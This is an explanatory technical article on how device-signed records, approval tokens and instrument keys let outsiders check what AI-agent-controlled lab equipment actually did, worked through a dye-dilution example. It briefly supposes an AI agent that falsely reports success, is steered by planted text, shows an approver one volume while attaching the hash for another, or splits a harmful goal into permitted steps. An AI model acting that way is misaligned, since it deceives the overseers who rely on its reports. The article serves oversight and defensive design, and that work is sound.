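# Hardware attestation and tamper-evident audit chains for AI-controlled laboratory equipment

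## What device-signed records are for, and how a laboratory run by AI is built

Hardware attestation provides evidence of what laboratory instruments did during an automated experiment. Each instrument holds a secret signing key and, after each step, signs a short statement of what it did, such as which wells it used and how much liquid it moved. Someone who was not present can later check that statement against the approved plan, which lists the steps, parameters and tolerances that a person or policy authorised before the run. The method matters most when an AI agent, a language model that chooses actions and calls software tools, designs the experiment and sends the commands. It is meant to let someone who trusts neither the agent nor its logs find out what the instruments did.

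Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend that the software around an agent log every tool call with its arguments and return value. They also say that an agent's own statement that it has finished must not replace the execution record. Their recommendations draw on experience with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory.

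Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that when an agent's software signs its own log, the signature proves only that a key held by that software produced the entry. If someone has swapped the model or modified the host computer, well-formed and correctly signed entries can describe events that did not happen, because, as Sokolov puts it, "the witness is also the suspect". A flight recorder avoids this problem because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it, whereas an agent's log is more like a logbook that the crew keeps. Sokolov is writing about the computer that runs the model, but the argument also applies to a pipetting robot, where the agent is even further from the disputed events.

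### Laboratories that agents already run

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defines a self-driving laboratory as one that autonomously selects, executes and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. King dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. The robot scientists Adam, which studied yeast genes, and Eve, which screened drug candidates, came later. General-purpose language models now direct experiments at scale. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a cloud laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots carry out experiments requested through software. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 compositions for making protein outside living cells. The two companies' joint paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a cost per gram 40% below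 the previous best. No person can watch a robot pipette that many mixtures, so anyone who doubts what happened in one of them has to rely on records.

Most connections between AI models and laboratory machines have been custom-built. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common Lab Agent Protocol, describes the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose software drives 28 devices of 16 types through hand-coded adapters.

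On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a general replacement for such adapters. The standard centres on a driver, which is software that sits between a device and whatever controls it and provides simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The driver also produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what a user can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. An agent reaches the driver through the Model Context Protocol (a common interface between models and software tools), the command line or code. Researchers at Genentech used MHS for a protein assay that spans a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. A group at Carnegie Mellon University ran dilution experiments about three times faster than before, with an agent directing equipment spread across three computers. According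 to Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*, MHS blocked six deliberately induced faults in the Carnegie Mellon set-up before any hardware moved.

These results are early, and most come from Anthropic and its partners. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats MHS as a proposal for an interface and warns that the safety limits a driver exposes are not guaranteed to be accurate. It also calls for an append-only record that links the high-level intent to the low-level commands. Limits stop some bad commands in advance, but an outsider cannot use them to check afterwards which of the permitted commands the hardware carried out. Anthropic's announcement describes no device-signed record that would make this check possible.

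### One command, from the agent to the pump

A harmless dilution of coloured water will serve as the example from here on. The approved plan has four steps:

1. Move 50 µL of dye from well A1 to well B1.
2. Add 150 µL of water from well A2 to B1.
3. Mix five times.
4. Read the absorbance of B1 at 520 nm.

Each volume may vary by up to 2 µL either way. If B1 starts empty, a correct run leaves 200 µL at a quarter of the dye's original concentration. The tolerances allow between 24% (48/(48 + 152)) and 26% (52/(52 + 148)) of the original concentration.

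*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes real equipment of this type, a Hamilton liquid handler with a robotic arm that carries plates to a separate absorbance reader. The experiments used food colouring and water. Agents operate the equipment remotely through structured tool calls, and the software checks each block of commands against a live digital model of the equipment when dispatching it.

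In step 1, the agent issues a tool call that names A1, B1 and 50 µL. It may ask for the wrong volume, or be steered by text planted in a document it reads. It may summarise the run as a success when the transfer failed. Sometimes its transcript will not contain the step. Anthropic describes Claude learning by trial how to align a laser, then writing a script that did the whole alignment as a single command. A transcript of that run would show only one call, although the hardware made many movements.

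The agent's plan goes next to the orchestrator, the software that turns it into commands and sends them to instruments. The orchestrator picks the liquid handler and fills in details that the agent left out, such as how fast to draw up the liquid. Anyone who administers the orchestrator, or has broken into it, can change 50 µL to 40 µL, drop the step or run it twice. Reports from the instruments also pass through the orchestrator, so the same person can write "50 µL, completed" into the log.

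The command then reaches the instrument PC, a general-purpose computer that runs the vendor's control software, often on Windows. This software breaks the transfer into low-level instructions (pick up a tip, move to A1, descend, draw up liquid) and usually writes its own run log. Malware, or anyone with an administrator account or a remote-support connection, can alter both the instructions and the log.

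The instrument's controller, an embedded computer that drives motors and reads sensors, uses a stored calibration constant to convert the volume into motor steps. Suppose the pump actually displaces 0.1 µL per step, so 50 µL takes 500 steps. If a technician or modified firmware changes the constant to 0.125, the controller commands 400 steps and the pump moves 40 µL, but the report still reads 50 µL.

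The pump has no software to attack, but a bubble or a blocked tip can reduce how much it delivers, and a person can fill A1 with water. The motor may make the same 500 steps in all these cases. Unless the instrument also senses liquid, its report covers only the movement, and the reader has to infer what is in B1.

How much protection a signature gives depends on where the signing key sits along this path. If the orchestrator signs the record, anything between it and the pump can falsify the report before it is signed. If the controller signs, the agent, the orchestrator and the instrument PC can still withhold or delay the record, but they cannot change it without invalidating the signature. The signature does not protect against problems with the controller's own software or calibration, or with the liquid. Attested boot, in which a device hashes each piece of software before running it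 and reports the hashes signed with its key, addresses part of the software problem. Checking the liquid requires independent sensors.

Signing records at the controller has two drawbacks. The controller may receive only axis positions and motor steps, without labels such as "well A1" or "dye", so someone has to translate its record back into the terms of the plan, and that translation needs protection too. The controller also cannot detect that a command was changed before it arrived. If the orchestrator changed 50 µL to 40 µL, an uncompromised controller would sign a record of 40 µL, and the change would be found only when somebody compared the record with the plan.

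### The cryptographic terms and the roles

A hash is a fixed-length number computed from a message or file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input, from a line of text to a full disk image, into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs that share a hash, so a laboratory can use a short hash to commit to a long plan. But anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't show who wrote the plan.

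A digital signature supplies that link. The signer holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. In outline:

- signature = Sign(private key, hash of record)
- Verify(public key, record, signature) = yes or no

A successful verification means that someone with the private key signed exactly this record, but the record may still be false. A liquid handler with the wrong calibration constant will sign a record of the wrong volume, and the signature will still verify.

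A valid signature can also be old. To rule out the replay of an earlier report, the checking party sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the device includes it in what it signs. In remote attestation, one system gives another checkable evidence about itself. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for this process, explains that a matching nonce shows the device signed after the checker generated the number. In a small experiment on an emulated security chip, Sokolov's checking program rejected an old signed report replayed against a new nonce. A nonce doesn't show when a measurement was taken, because a device can store a value for hours before signing it. If the checker sends a nonce at noon, a matching report shows that the liquid handler signed after noon, but the pump movement it records may have happened at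 ten.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. For example, an instrument maker might certify that a public key belongs to the liquid handler with a given serial number. A checker that holds the maker's public key can then recognise thousands of instruments without first collecting each one's key.

RFC 9334 is an informational document and not a formal standard, but its names for the parties are useful. In the dye run they fall out as follows:

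- The attester is the liquid handler, which produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier is the party or program that appraises this evidence under a stated policy and issues a result.
- The relying party uses the result to make a decision. It might be a customer of a cloud laboratory who has to accept or reject the absorbance reading.
- The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the instrument's ability to collect and sign evidence, for instance with a certificate for its key.

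The architecture also fits execution records fairly well. Birkholz and colleagues allow evidence to include telemetry, and the checks they list for a verifier include whether a value falls inside a range, such as 48 ≤ volume ≤ 52. In their own example with physical equipment, a machine connected to a hazardous chemical process requires evidence from the computer that will control it before accepting any command. With a record signed after the step, the equipment is the attester instead, and a laboratory could reasonably use both arrangements.

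RFC 9334 also covers devices made of several attesters. In a large router, for example, each module produces its own evidence and a main module forwards it. Similarly, a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader could each sign their own evidence, and the instrument PC could forward it. Without the instruments' signing keys, the PC could not alter that evidence undetected.

One organisation may hold several roles at once. This is harmless for internal quality control but a weakness in a dispute with an outsider, because a laboratory that runs the only verifier for its own instruments is again asking the outsider to take its word.

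### Whom the evidence has to withstand

The mildest case is an agent that makes mistakes. During Genentech's trial of MHS, foaming in the protein samples caused errors that Claude took for software bugs, and Digital Trends reports that it kept retrying the same command until a person explained that the fault was physical. An agent like this does not try to subvert the record, so any accurate log written below the level of the agent will show the repeated commands, whether or not the log is signed.

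A compromised orchestrator can alter the commands sent to an instrument and the reports that come back, replay an old good record, or leave out a bad one. Because it does not hold the instrument's key, signatures reveal altered reports and nonces reveal replayed ones. Detecting omissions requires an additional mechanism, such as a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous entry.

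A dishonest operator with physical access can open the case, load different firmware or try to extract the key, and in a laboratory this person may well own the instrument. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attesting device must often prevent its owner from modifying its attesting part or extracting its keys. They list protections ranging from ordinary separation between programs to special hardware that resists attacks on an opened chip or its power supply, but none of these stops an operator from pouring water into A1.

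The other checks depend on the vendor's assurances. A careless vendor can ship firmware that miscounts motor steps, and every record from a genuine, unmodified instrument will then be wrong but validly signed. A compromised vendor can do more harm. If the factory generates keys outside the instruments and copies them in, the keys are unencrypted at some point, and anyone who steals one can sign as that instrument from anywhere. Generating the key inside the device prevents this, but an attacker in the factory might still get the vendor to certify a key that the attacker controls. Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation shifts trust without removing the need for it, since someone must still trust the vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

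## Writing an approved plan that can be checked against a record

If a liquid handler signs a record of a 40 µL transfer, the record shows a divergence only if the approved plan specified a different volume for that step on that instrument. Protocols written for people often leave these details open. A chemist can follow "Dilute the dye about fourfold with water, mix well and read the absorbance", but both 50 µL of dye in 150 µL of water and 40 µL in 120 µL satisfy it. The instruction also specifies no instrument, well or wavelength, and "about" sets no limit. A program therefore can't check the record against it, and in a dispute each side can interpret it as strictly or loosely as it likes.

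A checkable plan breaks each step into separate entries. For step 1 of the dye run they might look like this:

| Entry | Step 1 | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument identity | Liquid handler LH-0417 | A record from a different machine also matches |
| Operation | Transfer liquid | Drawing up 50 µL and discarding it also matches |
| Typed parameters with units | From A1, to B1, volume 50 µL | A bare "50" could mean microlitres or millilitres |
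| Order or dependencies | Before step 3, the mixing | The robot mixes B1 before the dye arrives |
| Tolerance | 2 µL either way | Someone decides after the run how much error was acceptable |
| Expiry | 18:00 on the day of approval | Someone runs the step a week later on a different plate |
| Approver's signature | Covers every entry above | Someone rewrites the plan to fit the record |

The dependencies should cover only the order that matters. If the robot takes a fresh tip for each transfer, steps 1 and 2 can run in either order, because dye then water gives the same mixture as water then dye. Step 3 depends on both. If the plan required the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, a verifier would report a harmless swap as a divergence.

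Expiry matters because an approval depends on facts that can change, such as B1 being empty. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a general scheme for risky actions by AI agents, with examples from software deployment and medical prescribing. The agent collects signed statements from independent sources, each confirming one precondition. Each signature also covers an identifier for one declared action and an expiry time, and the software that authorises the action rejects expired statements. This limits the time between checking a fact and relying on it, but somebody could still fill B1 ten minutes after the check, so a laboratory would need a short expiry or a second check just before the transfer.

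### Turning a protocol into typed steps

Language models can now do part of the work of translating prose into these entries. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does it in stages. A model first looks for wrong parameters, missing steps and vague instructions, and revises the protocol up to 12 times. It leaves to a person any ambiguities that it cannot resolve from the evidence. The system then extracts each operation with its materials, parameters, dependencies and source sentence. Finally, fixed rules map the operations onto 26 standard action types, such as liquid transfer, incubation and plate reading. In one example, an instruction to add 100 µL of blue dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers. If the protocol never gave a number, the rules leave it blank instead of filling in a default.

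Two language models scored how faithfully the typed steps preserved the source protocols, and gave between 94.6 and 96.4 out of 100 for operations, details and relations between steps. LabCompiler did less well at the later stages, sending 74.7% of the work units to the device or person that experts had chosen. Of the units meant for automation, 63.3% produced code that passed the checks for the target device, and the code scored 53.8 out of 100 for carrying out the intended experiment. The system also struggled to repair vague instructions, and its best version scored 35.3 out of 100 on protocols made ambiguous on purpose. Li and colleagues ran no tests in a physical laboratory.

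Given these numbers, the approver should probably read and sign the typed steps rather than the prose. If the model misreads the prose and nobody checks the typed steps, the mistake becomes part of the approved plan, and an accurate record of the wrong experiment will match it. Errors in the device code are easier to detect because the laboratory generates that code after fixing the typed steps. If the code moves 500 µL instead of the approved 50 µL, the record will disagree with the plan.

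It also helps if the translating software lists its assumptions. In the Lab Agent Protocol (LAP) of Zhu and colleagues, an instrument's software can turn a free-text request into a proposed command. If asked for a "fine-step" X-ray scan, it proposes steps of 0.01 degrees and lists that number as an assumption.

### Canonical form, or why 50 µL and 0.05 mL need the same hash

A hash is a convenient way to tie an approval to a step, but it depends on the exact characters. The approver's software and the orchestrator might store the same transfer like this:

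- `{"volume": "50 µL", "from": "A1", "to": "B1"}`
- `{"to": "B1", "from": "A1", "volume": "0.05 mL"}`

A chemist would call the two versions of the command identical, but their hashes are different. If the approver signed the hash of the first version and the orchestrator submitted the second, the check would fail on a good command. After enough false alarms, staff would start to ignore the real ones.

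The remedy is a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing each step, which every party produces before hashing. Zhu and colleagues define theirs by two rules: convert values to standard units, and sort the field names alphabetically. They also put the instrument and the operation into the hashed text. With nanolitres as the agreed unit of volume, step 1 works out as follows:

1. Convert the volume. 50 µL × 1,000 = 50,000 nL, and 0.05 mL × 1,000,000 = 50,000 nL.
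2. Sort the fields, which gives "from", "to", "volume" in both cases.
3. Add the instrument and operation, and write everything without spaces: `{"capability":"transfer","instrument":"LH-0417","params":{"from":"A1","to":"B1","volume_nL":50000}}`
4. Compute the parameter hash as SHA-256 of this text.

Both versions now give the same hash. A 40 µL transfer gives a different hash because it contains 40000 instead of 50000. Changing only the liquid handler also changes the hash.

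A working system needs more rules than these two. It has to specify whether to write a whole number as 50 or 50.0, and a well as A1 or A01. Recording volumes in whole nanolitres avoids rounding errors, such as 0.1 + 0.2 giving 0.30000000000000004 in most programming languages. The system also has to specify which "µ" to use, because Unicode has two, a micro sign and a Greek letter, that look the same on screen but hash differently. The sorting must apply only to field names, since sorting the steps would change the order of the experiment.

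LabCompiler's typed steps would need further processing before hashing. Its rules merge different spellings of "microlitre" into one label, but each quantity also keeps its original text, so "200 ul" and "200 uL" still produce different files. The original text is useful to a reviewer, but it has to stay outside the part that the software hashes.

Comparing hashes shows only whether two values are exactly equal. This works for the command, which should be exactly 50 µL, but not for the measured result. If a sensor measures a delivery of 49.3 µL, the transfer is within tolerance, but comparing the hashes of 49.3 and 50 shows only that the values differ. The verifier therefore needs the plan's actual values as well as its hash, and the approver's signature has to cover the tolerances. The approval token in LAP has no field for a tolerance, so a laboratory using it would have to sign the tolerances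 separately.

### Approval in the Lab Agent Protocol

Zhu and colleagues published LAP in June 2026. Under their design, a program called the instrument agent wraps each instrument, receives commands from the AI agent and translates them into the vendor's own calls. The instrument agent also enforces approvals, and how much approval it demands depends on the safety class of the operation:

- S0 covers emergency stops and aborts, which the instrument agent always permits.
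- S1 covers routine, reversible and harmless operations, which need no token.
- S2 covers operations that are costly, hard to reverse or use up an irreplaceable sample. They need a fresh approval token or a standing grant under a policy.
- S3 covers hazards such as lasers, high voltage, or robots moving near people. These need a token signed by a designated safety authority, plus a report from the instrument agent that the physical interlocks are in order. The AI agent can never approve them alone.

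The token is a short signed message that lists the task, the instrument, the operation, the approver, the times of issue and expiry, the parameter hash and a single-use identifier. Suppose well A1 held the last of an irreplaceable sample, which would put step 1 in class S2. When the AI agent submits the transfer, the instrument agent holds it and asks for authorisation. A person reviews the request and signs a token. The instrument agent then recomputes the hash from the parameters it received and compares it with the hash in the token. It also checks the signature, the expiry time and its list of used identifiers. If every check passes, it runs the transfer once and keeps the identifier on the list until the token expires.

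An agent approved to transfer 50 µL cannot use the token to move 500 µL, because changing the volume changes the hash. It also cannot use the token on a second liquid handler or for a different operation. It cannot run the transfer twice on one approval, because the instrument agent has already recorded the identifier.

These protections depend on a careful approver, because a token for 500 µL is valid even if someone signed it without reading the request. Zhu and colleagues require the request to show readable values, side effects and the hazard class, and for S3 they recommend rate limits and a second approver. The AI agent relays the request to the approver, so a compromised agent could display 50 µL and attach the hash for 500 µL. The approver's own software should therefore compute the hash from the values on the screen and never accept one that came with the request.

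An understated safety class is worse in one respect, because no one is asked for approval. Each laboratory signs its own description of what an instrument can do and how dangerous each operation is. If a laboratory labels a hazardous operation S1, by mistake or to save time, the description's signature is still valid, and the instrument agent never requests a token. The proposed fix is a shared list of minimum classes for each type of instrument, but this requires an agreed vocabulary of instrument types, which LAP's first version does not define.

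The token also does not protect against a corrupted instrument agent, which can accept a valid token for 50 µL and send 40 µL to the controller. Detecting this requires an execution record signed by a component below the agent in the control path.

The biggest gap for auditing may be that LAP requires no token for S1 steps, which are routine and harmless. Pipetting coloured water is such a step, so the four steps of the dye run would need none. A laboratory that wants to compare every step with an approval would have to sign its S1 steps too, perhaps with one signature over the whole plan.

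LAP is a design specification, and Zhu and colleagues report no implementation or empirical test. Their first planned test uses a simulated X-ray instrument on a laptop and would check, among other things, that changing any approved parameter invalidates the token. This could confirm that the hashing works, but it would show little about whether busy people read what they sign.

### When the agent chooses its next step from the results

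The plans so far have been complete before the run starts. An agent that chooses its next step from earlier results cannot supply such a plan. Suppose an agent has ten empty wells and has to find how much dye, topped up with water to 200 µL, gives an absorbance of 0.50. It picks the next volume after each reading.

The laboratory could still approve exact steps, such as ten fixed volumes spread between 20 and 80 µL. Nobody has to wait during the run, and detection is as strong as possible. If the orchestrator changes 50 µL to 40 µL, the recorded volume falls outside the 48–52 µL window. But the agent cannot adjust the volumes as it learns, and may use most of the wells on volumes that the second reading had already ruled out.

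It could instead approve a range, letting the agent choose any volume from 20 to 80 µL. The agent still wouldn't have to wait, but with the 2 µL tolerance, the acceptable window would run from 18 to 82 µL, 16 times as wide as before. The check would therefore miss the change from 50 to 40 µL.

A person could instead approve each volume as the agent proposes it. That brings back the narrow window but adds a wait before every step. If each approval takes ten minutes, 20 steps add 3 hours and 20 minutes, and work stops when no one is awake to approve the next step. Putting more experiments in each round reduces the waiting but makes the review less thorough. A round of OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein campaign averaged about 6,000 mixtures, too many for anyone to check carefully.

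*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the range approach on a real instrument. People prepared a plate of 28 wells to test oxidants for making an orange-type azo dye, and an agent decided which wells to send to a machine that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. Before the campaign, the agent drafted limits on the wells, method, injection volume and number of injections, and a researcher approved them once. A separate switch let the agent act, and software checked every request against the limits.

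The agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. Step-by-step approval would have required someone to be available every 39 minutes on average. The 12 refusals and deferrals were for duplicate requests, conflicts over the instrument, a full queue and one submission made before the researcher had switched the agent on. None involved a forbidden well or method, so they provide little evidence of how well the limits hold up under pressure.

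The physical campaign also tested the agent's choices only in part, because the researcher told it to measure every well. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the stored data in 23 simulated campaigns with different injection limits. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, against an average of 14.5 for a random order, and it found that well in every campaign with a limit of eight or more. The simulation assumed 15 minutes per injection, so eight injections would take two hours and a fixed plan covering all 28 wells would take seven hours. These results support letting an agent adapt, but they come from one plate and one model, without a comparison to standard optimisation methods. In the single campaign that allowed 28 injections, the agent instead worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at the 21st.

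One episode shows why the approver should sign the limits. About 20 minutes after approval, the researcher raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went into the campaign record outside the approval process. The change was harmless, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But a dishonest operator could make the same edit after a run to hide that it had exceeded the limit. If the limits were signed, the edited version would fail verification. To change them, the researcher would have to sign an amendment containing the hash of the version it replaced.

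The plan must also define which runs it covers. The instrument made 20 campaign injections and 12 others, 11 before approval and one a blank during method development. An auditor with only the approved limits and the instrument's records would find 32 injections and could not tell which 12 were legitimate extras.

When a plan approves a range instead of a single value, a laboratory loses some of its ability to detect deviations. It can recover much of that ability by having the agent commit to each choice before the instrument moves. The agent signs "50 µL into B1", and a store outside the orchestrator's control keeps the statement. The verifier then checks that 50 µL is within the approved range and that the execution record matches 50 µL to within the 2 µL tolerance. A record of 40 µL now fails the second check. LAP already has the agent sign its commitment to a proposed command, which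 could serve this purpose. This method works only if the orchestrator doesn't hold the agent's key, and it doesn't detect a bad choice that the agent itself makes within the range.

A plan needs limits on totals as well as ranges for single transfers. Two transfers of 50 µL into B1 are each within 20–80 µL, but together they put 100 µL of dye in the well. The plan could allow one dye transfer per well and cap the total drawn from A1. LAP includes a spending cap for a whole reservation, and can use an optional coordinating program to detect sequences that are unsafe in combination. Limits on totals catch only the combinations that someone anticipated. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent can still split a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate, and suggests human review of new or unusual patterns. In a laboratory, a person would still approve steps outside the familiar range, even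 when the agent can run the rest alone.

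## Giving each instrument its own signing key

The approved plan for the dye run names the liquid handler LH-0417. A valid signature on an execution record shows only that someone used the right private key, which could be a copy. If a service engineer left with a copy of LH-0417's key on a laptop, the engineer could go home and sign a record of a 50 µL transfer, and the verifier would accept it.

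To conclude from a signature that LH-0417 made a record, a laboratory needs reason to believe that the signing key exists only in that machine. The evidence for this comes from how the manufacturer made the key and how people handled it afterwards. Siemens, several PC makers and a robot manufacturer have all shipped products whose keys also existed elsewhere.

### From the factory to the resale

Ideally, the instrument generates its own key pair and only the public key ever leaves it. This requires good random numbers, and even certified chips have occasionally generated weak keys. The factory then has to link the key to a serial number:

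1. LH-0417 generates a key pair on the production line.
2. It sends a certificate signing request, which contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
3. The factory checks that the request came from the machine on the bench, and adds the serial number.
4. The manufacturer's certification authority, the office or server that issues its certificates, signs a certificate linking the public key to LH-0417.

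The weak point is step 3, because the signature on the request would also verify if it came from a dishonest worker's laptop.

The OPC Foundation maintains OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial machines. The OPC Foundation's *Identities* tells manufacturers to put a globally unique identifier in the certificate and on the device, such as in a QR code, so that a technician can compare the two. The key is on a circuit board, so if an engineer replaces the controller board, the liquid handler keeps its label but has a different key. The manufacturer then has to issue a new certificate and revoke the old one. For equipment built from several devices, the specification gives each device its own identifier and the whole machine a shared one. The pump and arm boards of LH-0417 could then have separate keys, with certificates that name both the board and the liquid handler.

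The engineers' association IEEE standardised device identities of this type as 802.1AR. In the 2018 edition (IEEE, 2018), the manufacturer installs an initial device identifier (IDevID) in the device and protects it against modification. The owner's administrator can add locally significant device identifiers (LDevIDs). Pfaff explains in *Secure Device Identity Profile* that an IDevID cannot contain details such as a network address, because it describes the device as the manufacturer knew it at production. In the dye run, the IDevID would identify LH-0417 and its maker. An LDevID could add that this is the liquid handler in room 12 and that it may sign records until the end of 2027.

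IEEE designed these identities for admitting devices to a network, so a laboratory has to add its own rules for signing experiments. A useful rule from the OPC Foundation is that a device may use a long-lived certificate only to authenticate itself when it joins. Under this rule, LH-0417 would use its manufacturer's key to obtain a key from the laboratory, then sign execution records with the laboratory's key.

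To enrol LH-0417, a technician could connect it to a computer by a direct cable, with the network unplugged so that no other machine can answer in its place. The computer sends a nonce, LH-0417 signs it with the manufacturer's key, and the technician compares the serial number in the certificate with the label. LH-0417 then generates a second key pair for signing records and signs the new public key with the manufacturer's key, and the laboratory certifies it. The enrolment protocol that IEEE refers to also lets the certification authority, in this case the laboratory, generate the owner's key. A laboratory that expects disputes with outsiders should avoid that option, because it would have had a copy of the private key and could have used it to forge records. The technician must also get the manufacturer's own public key through a separate, trustworthy channel, because a fraudulent seller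 who supplied both the instrument and the key for checking it could make any instrument pass the check.

Replacing the record-signing key every year or so limits how long a stolen copy stays useful. The old key shouldn't be enough to authorise the new one, since a thief who copied it could then authorise a replacement too. Repeating the enrolment with the manufacturer's key avoids this. The laboratory needs to keep the old public keys for as long as anyone may want to check the old records.

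Some keys cannot be replaced. Slides from the UEFI Forum (2025), which publishes the standard for PC start-up firmware, describe leaked keys for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks this firmware. The hash used to recognise the right key is fused into the hardware, so machines remain vulnerable years after the leak.

The OPC Foundation says that device certificates should expire far in the future, and cites 802.1AR's recommended date of 31 December 9999. But the manufacturer's authority certificate may expire much sooner, after which nobody can fully verify the instrument's identity. The OPC specification's partial remedy is a signed file about the device, to which authorities that are still valid can add signatures. Someone may also break the signature algorithms before the device certificate expires. The 2018 edition of 802.1AR uses RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, and a large enough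 quantum computer could break both.

If someone copies the key, the certification authority adds the key's certificate to a signed list of revoked certificates. The laboratory must then decide which existing records it can still trust. Suppose it discovers on 10 October that someone copied the key around 1 October. It can reject every record dated from 1 October onwards, but the thief can backdate a forgery to 20 September. The laboratory therefore needs separate evidence of which records existed before the theft, such as log heads that an outside witness had already stored. Honest records from the first ten days of October also become doubtful, and the laboratory may have to repeat those experiments.

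Before selling LH-0417, the laboratory deletes its own keys from the machine, revokes their certificates and notes the date of the handover. The manufacturer's key stays, because the buyer needs it to enrol the instrument again. If the laboratory had signed its records with the manufacturer's key, the buyer could produce records that appeared to come from the laboratory.

### Where the key comes from and who could copy it

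| Source of the key | Who could copy it | What the laboratory takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Factory copies it into the instrument | Factory staff, or anyone who breaks into the factory's key store | The factory used a different key each time and deleted its copies |
| Secure chip generates it | Someone who can attack the opened chip or exploit a flaw in its design | The chip's design, its random numbers and the factory's certificate |
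| TPM generates it | The same people | The TPM maker's certificate, as well as the chip's design and random numbers |
| DICE derives it from a device secret and the firmware | Anyone who knows the device secret, or malicious code that reads the key from memory | The factory kept no copy of the secret, and the hardware hides it after start-up |
| Physically unclonable function derives it from the chip's structure | Malicious code that reads the key, or someone who can measure the chip closely enough | The structure is unpredictable, and the stored correction data doesn't reveal the key |

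Copying keys into instruments at the factory is cheap, and it works for controllers that cannot produce good random numbers. A vendor may also want a backup of the keys to restore an instrument's identity after a repair. But anyone who can read the backup can sign as any instrument in it.

A secure chip generates the key and never releases it. This prevents copying but not misuse, because malicious software on the controller can still make the chip sign "50 µL" after a 40 µL transfer. The attacker can do this only while controlling the software, whereas a copied key works until somebody revokes it. OPC UA doesn't require a secure chip. Its specification states only that devices "should" provide secure storage, and manufacturers choose how to create and protect keys. A laboratory therefore can't tell from OPC UA compliance whether its instrument's key is in a secure chip or an ordinary file.

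A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standardised secure chip, common in business PCs. It has a long-term endorsement key, which the TPM's maker usually certifies, and attestation keys, which sign reports about the computer's state. The draft IETF's *YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022) distinguishes initial from local attestation keys. The manufacturer creates the initial one and the owner creates local ones, much as in 802.1AR. Normally the endorsement key decrypts messages but does not sign, so the laboratory needs an indirect way to confirm that a new attestation key is in the certified TPM:

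1. The instrument PC sends the endorsement certificate and the new public attestation key.
2. The laboratory encrypts a random secret for the endorsement key and ties it to that attestation key.
3. The TPM releases the secret only if it also holds the attestation key.
4. The PC returns the secret, and the laboratory certifies the attestation key.

The attestation key can also cover an experiment's result if the PC includes the result's hash in the report that the TPM signs. Sokolov tried this on an emulated TPM, and the checking program rejected a forged result that came with a genuine report. But in a laboratory, the TPM will usually be in the instrument PC, and malware on that PC can give it the hash of a false result.

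The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) suits small controllers that have no room for a separate security chip. Each device contains a secret that only the start-up hardware can read. The device combines it with the hashes of its software, using a keyed hash called HMAC:

- s₁ = HMAC(device secret, hash of first program)
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, hash of main firmware)
- signing key pair = KeyGen(s₂)

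After computing s₁, the hardware blocks access to the device secret until the next restart. The first program, which is small and rarely changes, derives a long-lived identity key from s₁. It uses that key to certify the signing key and the hash of the main firmware. If a technician installs different firmware, s₂ changes and so does the signing key. The verifier then receives a certificate with a new hash and must decide whether to accept it.

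This detects modified firmware, but not necessarily the wrong calibration constant from the dye run. If the controller stores that constant as a setting outside the firmware, changing it from 0.1 to 0.125 µL per step leaves the hash and the key unchanged. The signing key is in ordinary memory while the controller runs, where malicious code can copy it. Installing repaired firmware produces a new key, which someone who copied the old one cannot compute without s₁ or the device secret.

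A physically unclonable function derives a key from tiny differences between chips, such as whether each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. This pattern varies slightly between starts. If each cell independently has a 5% chance of giving the wrong value, a 256-bit key that uses one cell per bit would come out right only about once in 500,000 starts (0.95²⁵⁶). If the chip instead takes a majority vote over 15 cells for each bit, the key comes out wrong about once in 21,000 starts. Real designs use more efficient error correction and need a margin for heat and ageing. The key isn't stored while the power is off, which makes it harder to steal from a switched-off instrument, but software can still leak it once the chip has derived it.

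### Old instruments behind a signing gateway

Few laboratories will replace a working plate reader just because it cannot hold a key. They can put a gateway, a small computer with its own secure chip, on the cable between the instrument PC and the reader. The gateway copies each command and reply, adds the time and signs the record with its own key. In step 4 of the dye run, the gateway might sign a command to read B1 at 520 nm and a reply of 0.50. If someone later changes 0.50 to 0.70 in the PC's log, the log will no longer match the gateway's signed record.

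The gateway signs only the traffic that passes through the reader's cable. A reader with a failing lamp can return 0.50 when the true value is 0.60, and the gateway will sign 0.50. If someone unplugs the reader and connects a laptop that imitates it, the gateway will sign the laptop's replies. Commands entered on the reader's front panel never pass through the cable, so the gateway doesn't record them.

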